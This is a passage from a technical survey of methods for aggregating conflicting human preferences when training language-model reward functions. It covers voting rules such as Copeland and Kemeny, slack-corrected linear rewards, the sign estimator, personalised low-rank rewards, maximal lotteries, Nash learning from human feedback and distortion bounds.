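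- If the winning option moves up in some evaluator's ranking and nothing else changes, it still wins. The move cannot raise any other option's score, and any new unanimous preference is in the winner's favour.

The method doesn't guarantee that two groups of evaluators who separately lead to the same ranking will still lead to it when pooled. Ge and colleagues give an example with groups of five and three people, in which option a wins in each group but option b wins when they vote together.

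The procedure solves up to m(m + 1)/2 linear programs for m options, or about two million for 2,000 options. It also assumes that every evaluator ranks options by a linear reward, which ensures that some θ satisfies all the unanimous preferences, since any evaluator's own weights do. If all the evaluators preferred the middle of three answers whose feature vectors lie on a line, no θ would satisfy the constraints, and the procedure could not fill the first position.

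Sparse data can cause the same failure. Ge and colleagues note that the rule does not need complete rankings, only the majority directions and the unanimous pairs, which a developer could estimate by sampling. But when each pair has only one label, every pair looks unanimous. In the earlier example with three prompts and one label on each, the labels conflict and the rule returns nothing.

Even when the rule works, it leaves the developer with many weight vectors that reproduce the chosen ranking but can order new responses differently. Some may even rank a new response below one that all the evaluators consider worse. Reinforcement learning also depends on the sizes of the reward gaps, which Copeland scores do not determine.

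### Corrections for individual options

In October 2026, Nasipuri and colleagues proposed a method that needs no assumption about the evaluators. It adds a separate correction s_a, which they call slack, to each option's linear reward:

r(a) = ⟨θ, x_a⟩ + s_a.

The corrections alone could produce any order, so the method keeps them as small as possible. It first sorts the options by how many others beat them, fewest first, and drops each majority preference that contradicts this order. This breaks every cycle, and the remaining majority preferences are the required comparisons. Unanimous preferences always remain. If everyone prefers a to b, then any option that beats a also beats b, and a beats b too, so b has more defeats and comes later in the order.

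A linear program then minimises the total size of the corrections, Σ|s_a|, while giving every required comparison a reward gap of at least η. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1, as in the definition of the best attainable margin.

The program always has a solution, and the corrected reward satisfies unanimity. The corrected reward reproduces the majority ranking whenever one exists, even if no linear reward can. If one option beats all the others, the corrected reward ranks it first. The method solves one linear program instead of the long series that the Copeland rule requires.

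However, the corrections exist only for options in the dataset. A new response has no correction, so the developer can deploy only θ, and the guarantees do not generally cover θ alone. They do when a linear reward can satisfy all the required comparisons with gaps of at least η, because the smallest total correction is then zero. The total can also be positive when a linear reward satisfies every comparison, if η is larger than the best attainable margin.

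#### An example with one feature

Nasipuri and colleagues show with a small example that minimising the corrections can give poor weights. Four options are described by a single feature, with values −3, −2, −1 and 60. The only evaluator ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3, and η is 1.

A positive weight ranks the options 60, −1, −2, −3 and reverses two of the evaluator's six comparisons, while a negative weight ranks them −3, −2, −1, 60 and reverses four. The positive weight is therefore better, but the program chooses θ = −1/62, or about −0.016.

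For weights θ between −1/62 and 1/63, the smallest possible total correction is 4 + 60θ, which rises from 3.03 at the lower end to 4.95 at the upper end. The total is smaller at the lower end because −2 and 60 are 62 units apart, so a tiny negative weight puts −2 ahead of 60 by the required gap. This saves more correction than getting the short comparisons right would.

The second version of the method therefore adds a penalty for errors that θ makes without the corrections. Ideally, the penalty would be a constant λ times the number of required comparisons on which θ alone falls short of the gap η. With a large enough λ, this penalty gives a positive weight in the example. Counting requires yes-or-no variables, which make the problem hard to solve for large datasets, so the practical version adds up the sizes of the shortfalls instead.

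Nasipuri and colleagues report that the practical version chooses θ = 0.0158 in the example when λ = 30, but the program as they define it does not. The total shortfall over all six comparisons is also smallest at θ = −1/62, so no value of λ changes the answer. The reported value is consistent with penalising only the three comparisons between neighbours in the ranking, in which case the two solutions tie exactly at λ = 30. The shortfall penalty thus has the same weakness as the Bradley–Terry loss, in that a few long difference vectors can outweigh a larger number of short ones.

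This method also has the weakness of the majority-based loss. The required comparisons depend only on which way each majority goes, and so does θ if ties are broken by a fixed rule. By the theorem of Ge and colleagues, θ alone therefore violates unanimity for some groups of evaluators, whatever the value of λ.

#### Results on the deliberation data

Nasipuri and colleagues used the version with the penalty in the comparison with Bradley–Terry described earlier. The table adds the version without the penalty and the running times. It covers the test on 500 questions from the Habermas Machine dataset, with 2,000 statements and 768 features. All error rates are for θ without the corrections.

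| Method | Required comparisons reversed | Unanimous | Majority but not unanimous | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest corrections | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% | 309 |
| With penalty for errors of θ | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% | 722 |
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% | 2,979 |

The paper reports a 16.12% reduction in reversals compared with Bradley–Terry. This figure is in percentage points, and the relative reduction is about 92%.

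With the penalty, the corrections totalled only about 0.0025 across the 2,000 statements. If θ were zero, putting each question's four statements in order would take corrections of 4η, or about 0.02 for all 500 questions at the η of 0.00001 used here. The linear part therefore accounted for most of the ordering.

None of the paper's tests used comparisons held out from the fit. This matters because a linear reward with 768 weights can fit chance effects of which five people judged each question. The four statements per question give at most three independent difference vectors, so the 500 questions provide at most 1,500, or about two per weight.

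The results with fewer features are consistent with this concern. With ten or twelve independent comparisons per weight, the method with the penalty reversed 2 to 3 percentage points fewer comparisons than Bradley–Terry. The advantage was 7 to 9 points with about three comparisons per weight, and 16 points with two. More features can also help a linear reward represent real preferences, so the pattern does not prove that the method fitted noise. A test on questions left out of the fit could distinguish between these explanations. Until someone runs one, the 1.39% shows that some weights fit this dataset well, but it is little evidence of how those weights would rank new responses.

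The researchers also generated artificial rankings that scattered to varying degrees around a linear evaluator's ranking. With 11 evaluators, 50 options and 25 features, the method with the penalty made the fewest errors at every level of disagreement, and its lead over Bradley–Terry grew as disagreement increased. These tests also measured errors on the same comparisons used for fitting.

### Counting reversed choices

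Another approach keeps every individual choice but counts all errors equally, whatever the size of the reward gap. The Kemeny rule from voting theory returns the ranking that reverses the fewest individual comparisons, and the linear Kemeny rule does the same among feasible rankings. The linear rule satisfies pairwise majority consistency, because the majority ranking has the fewest reversals on every pair. It also avoids the Copeland rule's problem with pooling, because a ranking with the fewest reversals in each of two groups also has the fewest in the combined group.

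The ordinary Kemeny rule satisfies unanimity, but Ge and colleagues prove that the linear version does not. Their example has seven features, 20 options and six evaluators. All six prefer option 1 to option 2, and a linear reward agrees only if θ₁ > θ₂. The other 18 options form six groups of three, and the majority order within each group requires one of

θ₂ > θ₃, θ₃ > θ₄, θ₄ > θ₅, θ₅ > θ₆, θ₆ > θ₇ and θ₇ > θ₁.

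Together with θ₁ > θ₂, these inequalities form a cycle, so at least one must fail. Reversing the unanimous preference adds six reversed choices. Reversing the order within a group affects three pairs, each of which divides the evaluators five to one, so it adds 3 × (5 − 1) = 12. The rule therefore reverses the unanimous preference. Requiring the rule to respect unanimous preferences prevents this, but the rule then no longer behaves well when groups merge.

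#### The sign estimator

The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues minimises the same count on sampled choices, but does so to estimate the direction of the population's average weight vector. It needs only one choice per pair and no record of who made it.

The method relies on the symmetry assumption described earlier, which ensures that most choices on any pair favor the option with the higher average reward. The average weight vector therefore ranks every pair the way most choices do, and no other weights reverse fewer choices in expectation. If the difference vectors include small ones in every direction, weights in any other direction reverse more choices in expectation. Under symmetry, the method recovers a θ that satisfies both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency.

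Bradley–Terry training can miss the direction of the evaluators' average weights even when the weights are symmetric around that average. Suppose half the evaluators have weights (2, −1) and half have (0, 1), so the average is (1, 0). Suppose also that each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model and that the difference vectors follow a normal distribution with no favoured direction. Aouad and colleagues prove that training then returns the direction of a weighted average in which evaluators count for more when their choices are less predictable. The longer vector, (2, −1), produces more predictable choices, so it is multiplied by 0.14, while (0, 1) is multiplied by 0.21. The fitted direction is about (0.28, 0.07), 13° from the average, and it rewards the second feature, which the evaluators value at zero on average.

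The paper's formula implies that an evaluator's influence levels off as their weights grow. This is milder than the paper's conclusion that training ignores evaluators with extremely strong preferences.

Without symmetry, the sign estimator can go wrong as well. In the earlier example of a mild majority and a strongly opposed minority, it would rank the option with the lower average reward first. Like the linear Kemeny rule, it can also violate unanimity.

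Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard in general. Ordinary gradient methods don't help, because a small change in θ usually reverses no choices and the gradient is then zero. Aouad and colleagues replace the count with a smooth S-shaped penalty and make it steeper during training. Their theorem applies to the exact minimum and bounds the error in the angle. The bound shrinks roughly as the inverse cube root of the number of choices, so halving it takes about eight times as many choices.

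The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. GPT-4o-mini, prompted with a summary of a real person's survey answers, estimated how likely that person was to prefer each response in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a vector of weights on 2,880 features to each simulated person, treated the average of these vectors as the truth, and generated choices from the individual vectors. The sign estimator reduced the angle between the learned weights and the average from about 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs that the two ranked differently from 11.6% to 8.2%, a relative fall of 29%.

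The result suggests that the method tolerates some asymmetry, because the simulated population did not have to be symmetric. The researchers also compared the weights with a known average rather than with noisy labels, so a method that fitted noise would have scored worse. However, every simulated choice came from a linear Bradley–Terry evaluator, and one language model produced all the underlying preferences. The test did not measure how often the learned reward reversed a unanimous preference.

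### Averaging separately fitted weights

If developers know who made each choice, they can fit a separate weight vector to each evaluator. Ge and colleagues suggest using these vectors to infer each evaluator's complete ranking and then applying a voting rule, as Ritesh Noothigattu and co-authors did in 2018 in a system for ethical decisions. A simpler option is to average the vectors.

The average is a nonnegative combination of the evaluators' weight vectors, so it never reverses a preference they all share, even between new responses. None of the other rules so far guarantees this for arbitrary linear evaluators. But averaging does not satisfy pairwise majority consistency, and its result depends on the lengths of the vectors, as in the four-option example.

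The six-option example shows both points. Two thirds of the evaluators have weights (1, 3) and one third have (−1, 0). The average over all evaluators is (0.33, 2), which gives the majority ranking a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. If we first scale each vector to length 1, no evaluator's ranking changes, but the average becomes (−0.12, 0.63) and the ranking becomes b′, b, a′, a, c′, c. Both averages put c′ above c, as every evaluator does, but only the unscaled average agrees with the majority on the other pairs.

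If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, a longer reward vector means more consistent choices. Estimating the lengths requires many choices from each person, and someone who is perfectly consistent has no finite best-fitting vector. Errors in the individual fits also weaken the guarantee, which then covers only preferences that all the fitted vectors share.

The simulated people in the sign estimator test each gave a probability for tens of thousands of pairs, far more than a real annotator could, but each evaluator sampled for the training data supplied only five choices. As a compromise, Aouad and colleagues tried sorting evaluators into a few groups and fitting one vector per group. Using two groups worked better than pooled Bradley–Terry training and better than using three or five groups. The sign estimator did better than all of them without using evaluators' identities.

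### Changing the comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and change the data. They analyse an ideal dataset in which the difference vectors point equally often in every direction, all have length 1, and are all judged by every evaluator. They prove that the reward learned from this dataset satisfies unanimity for every comparison, including those outside the dataset. The result holds for any differentiable, convex, nondecreasing penalty that is bounded below and has a positive slope at zero, as long as at least two evaluators have different directions.

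The proof uses the symmetry of the data, which means that for a θ of fixed length, each evaluator's share of the loss depends only on the angle between θ and that evaluator's weights. A smaller angle gives a lower loss. Suppose every evaluator favours some difference vector v, but θ gives it a negative score. Adding a suitable multiple of v to θ and rescaling the result to the original length reduces the angle to every evaluator's weights. This lowers the loss for every evaluator, so the original θ was not optimal.

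For the Bradley–Terry loss with uniform directions and equal lengths, the equations in the paper's appendix imply that the gradient is zero exactly when θ points in the same direction as the average of the evaluators' weight vectors, each first scaled to length 1. Training on ideal data therefore amounts to averaging the evaluators' directions, and it doesn't require knowing who made which choice.

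A developer can divide each difference vector by its length before computing the loss. This leaves every linear evaluator's preferences unchanged. In the six-option example, it changes the Bradley–Terry weights from about (0.42, 0.09) to (0.27, 1.14). The new weights rank c′ above c and happen to reproduce the whole majority ranking. The earlier finding that real reward models learn too little from pairs with similar embeddings also suggests that rescaling is worthwhile.

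Difference vectors with uniform directions or equal lengths are not enough to guarantee unanimity unless both conditions hold. Hollender and Kraiczy show that when directions are uniform but difference vectors are slightly longer along one axis, Bradley–Terry training can still reverse a preference shared by two nearly opposed groups. When lengths are equal, common directions can still dominate the loss. Real difference vectors are unlikely to cover 768 dimensions evenly, and the theorem does not specify how many comparisons would be sufficient. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for over-represented directions, giving those comparisons less weight, and collecting new comparisons in directions that have few.

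Bradley–Terry training can violate pairwise majority consistency even with ideal data. Suppose 51% of evaluators have weights (1, 0) and 49% have (0, 1). The majority sides with the larger group whenever the two groups disagree, so only the direction (1, 0) satisfies the requirement on every comparison, but Bradley–Terry training returns (0.51, 0.49). If the shares were reversed, only (0, 1) would satisfy the requirement, while the trained weights would barely change. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether the requirement is desirable here, since many developers would prefer a compromise to a rule that decides every disputed comparison in favor of a slightly larger group.

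## Several rewards or randomised choice instead of one ranking

All the methods so far give everyone the same ranking. A developer can instead learn a separate reward for each evaluator, or let the language model choose among answers at random, with probabilities that depend on the evaluators' votes. Learning separate rewards usually requires a record of which evaluator made each choice, and choosing answers at random means the same question can get different answers.

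### Personal rewards built from shared parts

Fitting 768 weights to each evaluator separately would take more comparisons than most people will provide. Low-rank reward models get by with fewer. They assume that everyone's reward is a mixture of the same few basis rewards, and that people differ only in the proportions. One such model is LoRe, which Bose and colleagues introduced in 2025. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, writes the reward of evaluator i in LoRe as

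r_i(a) = w_i1 · v_1(a) + … + w_iK · v_K(a),

where v_1 to v_K are the basis rewards and the w's are that person's weights, which cannot be negative and add up to 1. If every basis reward is linear in the features, so is every personal reward. For 1,000 evaluators and 768 features, separate fits would need 768,000 numbers. Six basis rewards need 4,608, plus six weights per person, or 10,608 in all.

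Training fits the basis rewards and everyone's weights together by maximising the Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded choices. To add a new person, the developer keeps the basis rewards fixed and fits only that person's K weights. Freedman cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that ten comparisons can be enough to fit these weights.

A model with one basis reward is an ordinary reward model, and a model with too few still learns a compromise between people's preferences. In the three-evaluator cycle, the weights on three features were (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3). Three basis rewards, one per feature, recover each person's ranking exactly. Two basis rewards cannot do this if everyone's weights on them are zero or positive, just as two features with positive weights cannot produce a cycle. Freedman allows negative weights, so two are enough.

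If each person can have their own answer, the conflict disappears. The three evaluators get a, b and c, and each receives a reward of 3, whereas any single answer gives them an average of 2. But the majorities still form a cycle, so personal rewards do not determine which answer to give when a single answer has to serve all three, as with a public statement or a reply to a user the developer knows nothing about. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalised answers may narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold.

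### Voting with personal rewards

Freedman adds a voting step for these cases. The language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The developer can recruit new jurors as values change, without learning new basis rewards.

The test used simulated jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Freedman set their typical values by hand along six moral dimensions, such as care, loyalty and purity, and used those dimensions as the basis rewards. The fitted rewards ranked 86% to 91% of answer pairs in the same order as the jurors' true rewards. Juries of 30 then voted on three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Juries from a single century chose the same answer under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases, but juries drawn from all three centuries did so on only one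 of the three questions. The table gives their most common choice and the share of 200 randomly drawn juries that made it.

| Question | Most first places | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 16th-century favourite, 55% | 16th-century favourite, 67% | 20th-century favourite, 66% | 20th-century favourite, 66% |
| Marriage | 16th-century favourite, 47% | 16th-century favourite, 41% | 20th-century favourite, 70% | 20th-century favourite, 80% |
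| Witchcraft | Favourite of both, 63% | Favourite of both, 88% | Favourite of both, 93% | Favourite of both, 81% |

The two rules that depend on first places favoured the sixteenth-century jurors, who agreed closely. The percentages also show that the outcome often depended on which 30 people sat on the jury. Because Freedman chose both the jurors' values and the basis rewards, the experiment shows that the voting rule can matter, but not how often it would with real people. It also does not test whether training can find good basis rewards.

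### Maximal lotteries

A voting rule that returns one winner has to break a cycle somewhere. A maximal lottery instead gives each option a probability. Let M(a, b) be the share of evaluators who prefer a to b minus the share who prefer b to a. Imagine a game in which two players each pick an option without seeing the other's choice, and the first player receives M(a, b) from the second. A lottery p is maximal if it never loses on average, whatever the opponent picks:

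Σ_a p(a) · M(a, b) ≥ 0 for every option b.

At least one such lottery always exists. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so the game is in equilibrium.

In the symmetric cycle, each majority is two to one, so each margin is 1/3. The three conditions are

- (p_c − p_b)/3 ≥ 0 against a,
- (p_a − p_c)/3 ≥ 0 against b, and
- (p_b − p_a)/3 ≥ 0 against c.

Together they require p_c ≥ p_b ≥ p_a ≥ p_c, so each option has a probability of one third, as in rock, paper, scissors.

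When the three types had shares of 45%, 35% and 20%, the margins were 0.3 for a over b, 0.6 for b over c, and 0.1 for c over a. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so a gets 60%, b gets 10% and c gets 30%. Bradley–Terry training ranked b first on the same data.

If one option beats all the others, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty. In the earlier four-option example, it therefore chooses a, the majority favourite that no linear reward could rank first. The lottery uses only the margins, so a's position in feature space does not affect the choice.

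However, the lottery does not give minorities a proportional share. If 51% of evaluators prefer one of two answers, that answer gets all the probability, and a shift of two percentage points would give all of it to the other answer. According to Halpern and colleagues, exact duplicates of an answer do not affect the lottery, but near-duplicates can, no matter how similar they are.

Another objection is that randomised answers are unpredictable in substance, not just in wording, which language models already vary. Two people could ask whether the same post breaks a platform's rules and get opposite replies. The developer could draw an answer once and keep it, but chance would then permanently decide which group's preferred answer is used. In the symmetric cycle, the lottery treats the three types equally before the draw, but whichever answer is drawn, two thirds of evaluators prefer one particular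 other answer to it. Variation is easier to defend in creative writing, where Halpern and colleagues count the diversity of sampled answers as a benefit.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model cannot list all its possible answers and solve the game directly. Nash learning from human feedback, which the 2023 paper of that name introduced, applies the same idea to whole language models, or policies. Write P(π, π′) for the chance that an evaluator prefers a response from π to one from π′. Training looks for the π with the best result against its strongest opponent, where the score is

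P(π, π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_base) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_base).

The last two terms penalise each player for drifting from the original model, and τ sets the size of the penalty. In practice, the language model plays against versions of itself. It writes responses, a preference model estimates which ones evaluators would prefer, and training makes the preferred responses more likely. For a single prompt with no penalty, the result is the maximal lottery.

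In the symmetric cycle, reinforcement learning on the Bradley–Terry reward leaves the answers' original odds unchanged, whereas Nash learning with a small penalty moves each answer's probability towards one third. The Nash result depends on a preference model that evaluates both responses jointly. If the model instead computed each win rate from the difference between two linear scores, it would again produce a single linear ranking.

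### Why win rates do not reveal average utility

Rewards and lotteries fitted to win rates may not give people what they value most on average. Suppose each answer has a utility from 0 to 1 for each person, and people choose by the Bradley–Terry model. Someone who values a above b by t then picks a with probability 1/(1 + e^(−γt)), where a larger γ means more consistent choices. The table shows a population with γ = 10.

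| Group | Share | Utility of a | Utility of b | Chance of choosing a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 31.6% | 1 | 0 | 99.995% |
| Majority | 68.4% | 0 | 0.1 | 26.9% |
| Whole population | 100% | 0.316 | 0.068 | 50% |

On average, a is worth 4.6 times as much as b. Exchanging a and b throughout gives a second population, in which the win rate is still 50% but b is worth 4.6 times as much as a on average. A method that uses only win rates cannot tell these populations apart, because a preference ten times as strong does not make a person's choices ten times as lopsided. The sign estimator avoids the problem by assuming a symmetric population, which rules out both populations.

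*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) states the general result that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences. But in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility if each evaluator's utility is linear in the features with a weight vector of length 1, evaluators answer without error, and the developer can ask about any direction in feature space. If the questions' difference vectors q point in uniformly random directions, then averaging q over all of a person's questions, with zero in place of q whenever they don't answer "yes", gives a fixed multiple of that person's weight vector. Averaging over everyone's answers therefore gives the same multiple of the population's average weight vector.

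The results are compatible because fixing the length of the weight vectors sets in advance how strongly people care. If a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1) in the table, the minority's weights are (1, 0) and the majority's are (0, 0.1). Scaling the majority's vector to length 1 changes it to (0, 1), which gives b the higher average reward, 0.684 against 0.316. Whether this scaling is a correction or an error depends on whether people's feelings really differ in strength, which cannot be determined from the comparisons in the theorem.

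### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a training method can lose. A method's distortion is the highest possible value, over all populations, of

(best attainable average utility) / (average utility under the method),

with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that people may get half of what they could have had. When each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

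D = (γ/2) · (1 + e^(−γ)) / (1 − e^(−γ))

for every number of options. The proof extends the last example to many options, one of them far more valuable than the rest, with every win rate at 50%.

Nash learning achieves this limit exactly. To see why, write ū(x) for the average utility of x and σ for the logistic function. The slope of σ is 1/4 at zero and falls on either side, so for any two policies x and y,

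(win rate of x against y) − 1/2 ≤ γ · (ū(x)/4 − ℓ · ū(y)),

where ℓ = (σ(γ) − 1/2)/γ is proportional to the average slope over the largest possible utility gap. The policy from Nash learning wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. With those two policies as x and y, the left-hand side is at least zero. The best policy therefore has at most 1/(4ℓ) times the average utility of the Nash policy, and 1/(4ℓ) equals D.

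With no limit on how far the language model can move from the base model, standard training puts all of the model's probability on the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that the model's distortion is then at most D².

| γ | Nash learning, and the limit for any method | Upper bound for standard training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large γ, standard training has a distortion of at least about γ, which is twice that of Nash learning. These results apply to one prompt at a time and assume that every response can have its own score. A linear reward on fixed features could do worse.

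#### When the model must stay close to its starting point

Nash learning has the same bound when a limit on the KL divergence keeps the language model close to the base model. Under that limit, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with γ. Suppose that γ = 10 and that one person in 5,000 assigns a utility of 1 to answer b and 0 to answers a and c. Everyone else assigns 0.1 to a, 0 to b and 1 to c. Almost all the recorded comparisons pair a or b with c, and c nearly always wins. Answer b beats c slightly more often than a does, because b's few supporters choose it reliably, so b gets a higher reward than a. If the base model hardly ever writes c, the KL limit prevents training from making c common. Training therefore shifts probability from a to b, although the average utility of a is 500 times that of b.

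In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the base model writes. They analyse standard training with rewards clipped to a fixed range and find that, for a representative range of KL limits, distortion grows in proportion to γ · B, apart from logarithmic factors. Here B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequencies in the two sources. When the frequencies match, distortion is proportional to γ, so standard training is within a constant factor of the best possible. This considerably weakens the case for replacing standard training to improve average utility, at least for developers who collect comparisons between responses from their own current model.

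#### Linear evaluators without errors

As γ grows, people's choices become perfectly consistent and D becomes infinite, because consistent choices don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) shows that linear utilities keep distortion finite even when choices are perfectly consistent. The paper assumes that rankings are complete, that the entries of every weight vector and feature vector are nonnegative and add up to 1, and that each evaluator's weight vector is a weighted average of the options' feature vectors.

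Earlier bounds for consistent voters grow with the number of options, which is practically unlimited for a language model. Here the bounds depend only on the number of features, d. Ignoring constants, the best randomised rule has a distortion of √d, and the best rule without randomness has one between d² and d³. The d³ bound comes from a simple rule that shortlists the option with the highest value on each feature, then picks the shortlisted option that the most people prefer to the others on the list. Everyone gives some feature a weight of at least 1/d, and the option shortlisted for that feature has a value of at least 1/d on it, so each person's favourite on the list is worth at least 1/d² to them. The winner is the favourite of at least 1/d of people, so its average utility is at least 1/d³. No option can average more than 1, so the distortion is at most d³.

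For 768 features, d² is about 590,000, so the worst-case bound guarantees almost nothing. Particular sets of rankings can be much more informative, and the researchers use linear programs to find the option or lottery with the lowest possible distortion for each set. On film ratings and a survey of opinions about abortion, worst-case distortion fell as they used more features, whereas the general bounds suggest it would rise.

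#### Different lotteries for different groups

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, combine Nash learning with personalisation. Their method keeps a lottery for each of several groups, which may overlap, and mixes the lotteries of the groups a user belongs to. With enough data, every group's distortion is at most D, measured against the best single lottery for that group. The method needs only one comparison per person, and the amount of data required grows logarithmically with the number of groups.

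When group membership predicts tastes, the result can be much better than D. Suppose half the users value only the first of two answers and the other half value only the second. Any single lottery gives an average utility of 1/2, but giving each group its favourite gives 1. In a test based on real people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. However, the test used comparisons simulated from those ratings, and four coffees are a much easier problem than open-ended text.

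### What one or two answers per person reveal

A developer may prefer an answer that everyone finds acceptable to one that half the users love and half hate, even if both have the same average utility. A developer who collects only one anonymous comparison per person cannot distinguish these cases. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three populations that each split 50–50 when they have to choose between two answers.

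| Population | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choice varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always choose a, half always b | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same person twice identifies lasting disagreement between people, and an option to abstain identifies a lack of preference. The first test assumes that a person's two answers are independent given the person's type. If people remembered their first answer and repeated it, random choices would look like firm convictions.

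Asking each linear evaluator two different questions reveals much more than asking one. Suppose one population is split evenly between weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and another between (0, 1) and (0, −1). Any single question splits each population in half. But if each person is asked about both difference vectors (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), everyone in the first population gives the same answer to both questions, while everyone in the second gives opposite answers.

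Ge and colleagues prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of weight vectors, under the same assumptions as before about vector length and available questions. The result also holds when people choose with Bradley–Terry randomness. One comparison per person is enough if people say only whether they strongly prefer the first response, for almost any fixed threshold of "strongly". A developer who knows the whole distribution could look for answers that few people strongly dislike, or for a small set of answers that gives nearly everyone something they want.

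### Costs and the need to link answers

A distribution can be identified in principle with unlimited data, but estimating it in practice takes a lot of data. With 768 features, a random question usually points in a direction that has little to do with what a person cares about, so each answer gives little information. A variance calculation suggests that estimating even the average weight vector to within 0.1, when its length is at most 1, takes roughly 120,000 people. The second answer from each person helps to estimate how people differ, which takes even more data. A low-rank model would reduce the number of directions to estimate if the basis rewards were already known.

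Ranking eight responses takes eight scores with a reward model, but Nash learning needs 28 judgments if it compares every pair, and its training also needs an opponent to generate responses. Voting with personal rewards adds little computation for each juror because the jurors share the basis rewards, but the language model has to generate several candidates for every answer it gives.

The methods also need different information about people. Maximal lotteries and ordinary Nash learning work with anonymous choices. The method of Brodkey and colleagues needs each user's group membership during both training and use, and low-rank models need several choices that the developer can attribute to the same person. Two-question designs need only a tag that links the two answers, and the developer can delete the tag after recording the answers as a pair.
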